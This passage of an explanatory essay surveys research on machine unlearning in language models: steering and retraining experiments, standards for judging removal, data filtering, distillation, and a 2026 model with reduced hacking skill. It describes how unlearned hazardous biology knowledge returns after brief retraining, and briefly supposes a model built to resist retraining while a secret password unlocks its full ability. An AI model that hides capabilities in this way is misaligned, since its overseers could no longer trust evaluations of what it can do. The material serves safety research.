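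Xiang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by computing their vectors from questions about other authors. They did choose the steering strength and the number of layers steered using the same questions on which they measured recovery, but this couldn't have passed on many answers. Even choosing the best of 1,000 settings would have conveyed at most about 10 bits of information, far too little to specify the answers to forty questions. The choice could still have made recovery look larger than it would be on new questions, and the researchers meant the measured recovery as an upper limit.

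Guessing is a more serious worry. If steering merely stops a model from answering "I don't know", the model will guess, and some guesses about an author's birthplace or usual genre will be right. Xiang and colleagues found that random vectors produced only small gains. But random vectors may stop fewer "I don't know" answers, so this comparison doesn't show how well the model would do by guessing.

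Steering a model that never learned the facts would show whether the recovery is evidence of hidden knowledge. The researchers could teach a second copy about the other 198 authors only, then train it to answer "I don't know" about the missing two. The answers it is trained to avoid would have to be invented, because the real ones would teach it the facts. The researchers would then add the same vector to both models at the same strength. If the unlearned model rose from 3% to 50% and the other from 3% to 8%, most of the recovery must have depended on something in the unlearned weights. If both rose to 50%, the result would be no evidence of hidden knowledge.

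O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran something close to this control. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove texts about dangerous biology. They then optimised changes to the models' activations on one set of questions and tested the changes on others. The changes were effective on multiple-choice questions, even though the models had never learned the material, but not when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes taught general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

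Such tricks can raise scores substantially, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. This weakens the result for Zephyr. RMU disrupts the model's processing of a whole question, probably including its ability to use such tricks, so part of Zephyr's recovered score may have come from better guessing. Zhong and Raghunathan didn't train their directions on test questions, so the directions are unlikely to have supplied the answers, but a never-trained model would be a useful check here too.

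### Three standards of removal

The simplest standard is that a model has lost a capability when it no longer shows that capability. A model can meet this standard and still have the capability if it was trained to refuse or was asked in the wrong language. Testing more prompts makes the standard harder to meet, but it can't rule out that some other prompt would bring out the capability.

Requiring instead that no trace of the knowledge remain in the activations would be too strict if every trace of the subject counted. Zhong and Raghunathan used the directions that unlearning had changed to detect when a model was dealing with a forgotten topic. Their method flagged 91% of the Harry Potter model's responses on the topic but only about 36% of the RMU model's, even though the Harry Potter model had resisted recovery most. The method may have detected a sign of the unlearning itself, which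 could remain even if the knowledge were gone.

The same standard can also be too lenient. A probe might find nothing at the layer where RMU has pushed every activation towards the same point, even if the knowledge is intact in the weights of later layers. The result also depends on the probe, since a more complex one might detect knowledge that a linear one misses. A better standard would require that a probe find no more than it would in a model that never learned the subject, but the knowledge could still be in weights that aren't currently affecting the activations.

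The third standard is *relearning cost*, or how much data or training brings the lost performance back. If unlearning has removed the knowledge, teaching it again should cost as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. We can write the saving as

saving = 1 − (cost for the unlearned model) / (cost for the never-trained model).

Suppose a never-trained model needs 500 training steps to reach a certain score and an unlearned model needs 50. The saving is 1 − 50/500 = 0.9. It would be 0 if unlearning had removed the capability completely, and 1 if a different prompt restored the performance without any training.

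This comparison also deals with the mimic objection. Training on the forgotten texts supplies the answers, so relearning them is no evidence that a model had kept them. Only the speed of relearning is evidence, because both models have access to the same texts.

### The silent speaker and the learner

Lee and colleagues showed that the first and third standards can give very different results. They trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the match was nearly perfect. Its outputs on these texts now showed no more knowledge of Korean than those of a model that had never seen any. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

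They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. Its outputs matched too, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had imitated. The advantage therefore came from the weights the bilingual model had kept.

The English-only model was trained on only half as much text in total, and extra training of any kind may make a model learn faster. But Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic when both models had the same number of training steps. They trained one model on all four operations and gave the other English text in place of multiplication and division.

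Aristotle's *On the Soul* distinguishes two senses of being potentially a knower, which helps to describe these cases. Someone who has never studied grammar is a potential knower of it in the first sense, because human beings can learn grammar. Someone who has studied it is a potential knower in the second sense, because they can use their knowledge whenever they wish, if nothing outside prevents it. Similarly, a baby in London can speak Korean in the sense that it can learn to, while a Korean speaker who is silent can speak it without learning anything more.

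A model that refuses to use Korean, but would use it if someone worded the request differently, is like the silent speaker, and the English-only model is like the baby. Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model is more like an adult who spoke Korean as a small child and has forgotten it. This person couldn't order a meal in Seoul, but might relearn the language faster than a beginner would learn it.

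It would be misleading to say that this adult or the model can speak Korean. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model lacks the capability if no prompt or other background condition brings it out. But it seems to have kept part of the capability's causal basis, perhaps a way of grouping Korean characters or some of the grammar. Unlearning can therefore remove a capability without removing everything that made it possible. Aristotle's distinction doesn't have degrees, but a model can fall anywhere between the two cases, depending on how much training it needs to relearn the capability.

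The measurement depends on how someone retrains the model. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights, and used whichever recovered the most. Even so, slow relearning isn't conclusive evidence of removal. A developer might find a way to make a model resist retraining on a subject while a secret password still unlocked its full ability. Retraining would then take at least as much work as teaching the subject to a model that had never learned it, but the password would restore the ability without any training. The relevant measure is therefore the effort required by the easiest method of recovery, and nobody can try them all.

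### Retraining on something else

Retraining on unrelated text gives clearer evidence that a capability was hidden rather than removed, because such text can't teach the model the knowledge it seems to have lost. O'Brien and colleagues applied this test to *circuit breaking*, a method related to RMU that trains a model so that its activations for harmful texts are perpendicular to the original ones. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their performance on hazardous biology.

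The Wikipedia text probably didn't teach the circuit-broken models the answers, even though some of the articles are about biology. The researchers gave the same text to their filtered models, which had never learned the material, and those models didn't improve. The circuit-broken models must therefore have kept much of their knowledge, as did the model that regained its chemistry after training on cookery and history.

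A second experiment shows that circuit breaking can have very different effects from ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but the circuit-broken models tended not to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. A person who knows nothing about a subject can usually still find an answer in a text, so missing facts alone can't explain the circuit-broken models' failure.

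### Models that never had the knowledge

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. For their most heavily filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a second program to decide which of the flagged documents in the final stage were actually a problem. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

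The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Researchers can usually undo safeguards added after a model's main training within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' 2023 explanation that later training typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. A filtered model lacks those underlying capabilities in the filtered subject.

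But a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in a prompt, as the experiment with the abstracts shows. The model then has a specific ability for as long as the text is available, as with the pasted table of atomic weights. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use such text, but no combination tested withstood both retraining and an abstract in the prompt.

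Filtering also comes too late for a model that has already been trained. For this case, Lee and colleagues propose *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the old model, which may only suppress the unwanted skill, then train a model with random initial weights to imitate its outputs. The new model learns the skills that still appear in those outputs, but they contain little that would teach it the suppressed one. In several of their tests, the new model relearned that skill nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

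Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the suppressed one, can only remove a skill as well as the suppression did. After RMU, the small arithmetic model still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% after a method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all next tokens. Distillation was less effective after RMU than after the other method, perhaps because the old model's outputs passed traces of the skill to the new one.

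Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially and then repairing it. They replaced the suppressed weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is a set of random numbers, β sets their size, and α controls how much of the old model to discard. If a weight is 0.8, its random number is −0.5, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.29. They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. As α increased, relearning became slower and the repair took longer. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, but at the cost of an average drop of 4.88% on MMLU.

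This fits the idea that a capability has a causal basis in the weights. Two models can give the same outputs on every text in an experiment while only one retains traces of a skill. Training new weights to copy the outputs loses most of those traces, but training the old weights to produce new outputs doesn't.

Filtering may work less well for skills than for facts. A model can't easily deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, but it may be able to work out how to attack a program from general knowledge of programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, may be an example. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still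 far above the 33% that its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored.

The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so about 83% of the improvement didn't depend on the removed material. Much of the remaining training probably also helped the model hack, since finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit.

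K3.1 Pro may still have learned the kind of material that was removed. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes it as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training. If the base had already learned from texts about cyberattacks, removing similar material later would have reduced the model's practice without taking away what it knew. The lost 9.5 points might then come back after very little training. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and anyone who has them can measure how much training is needed. To determine how much of the skill was lost, researchers would also need a comparable model whose base was never trained on such texts.
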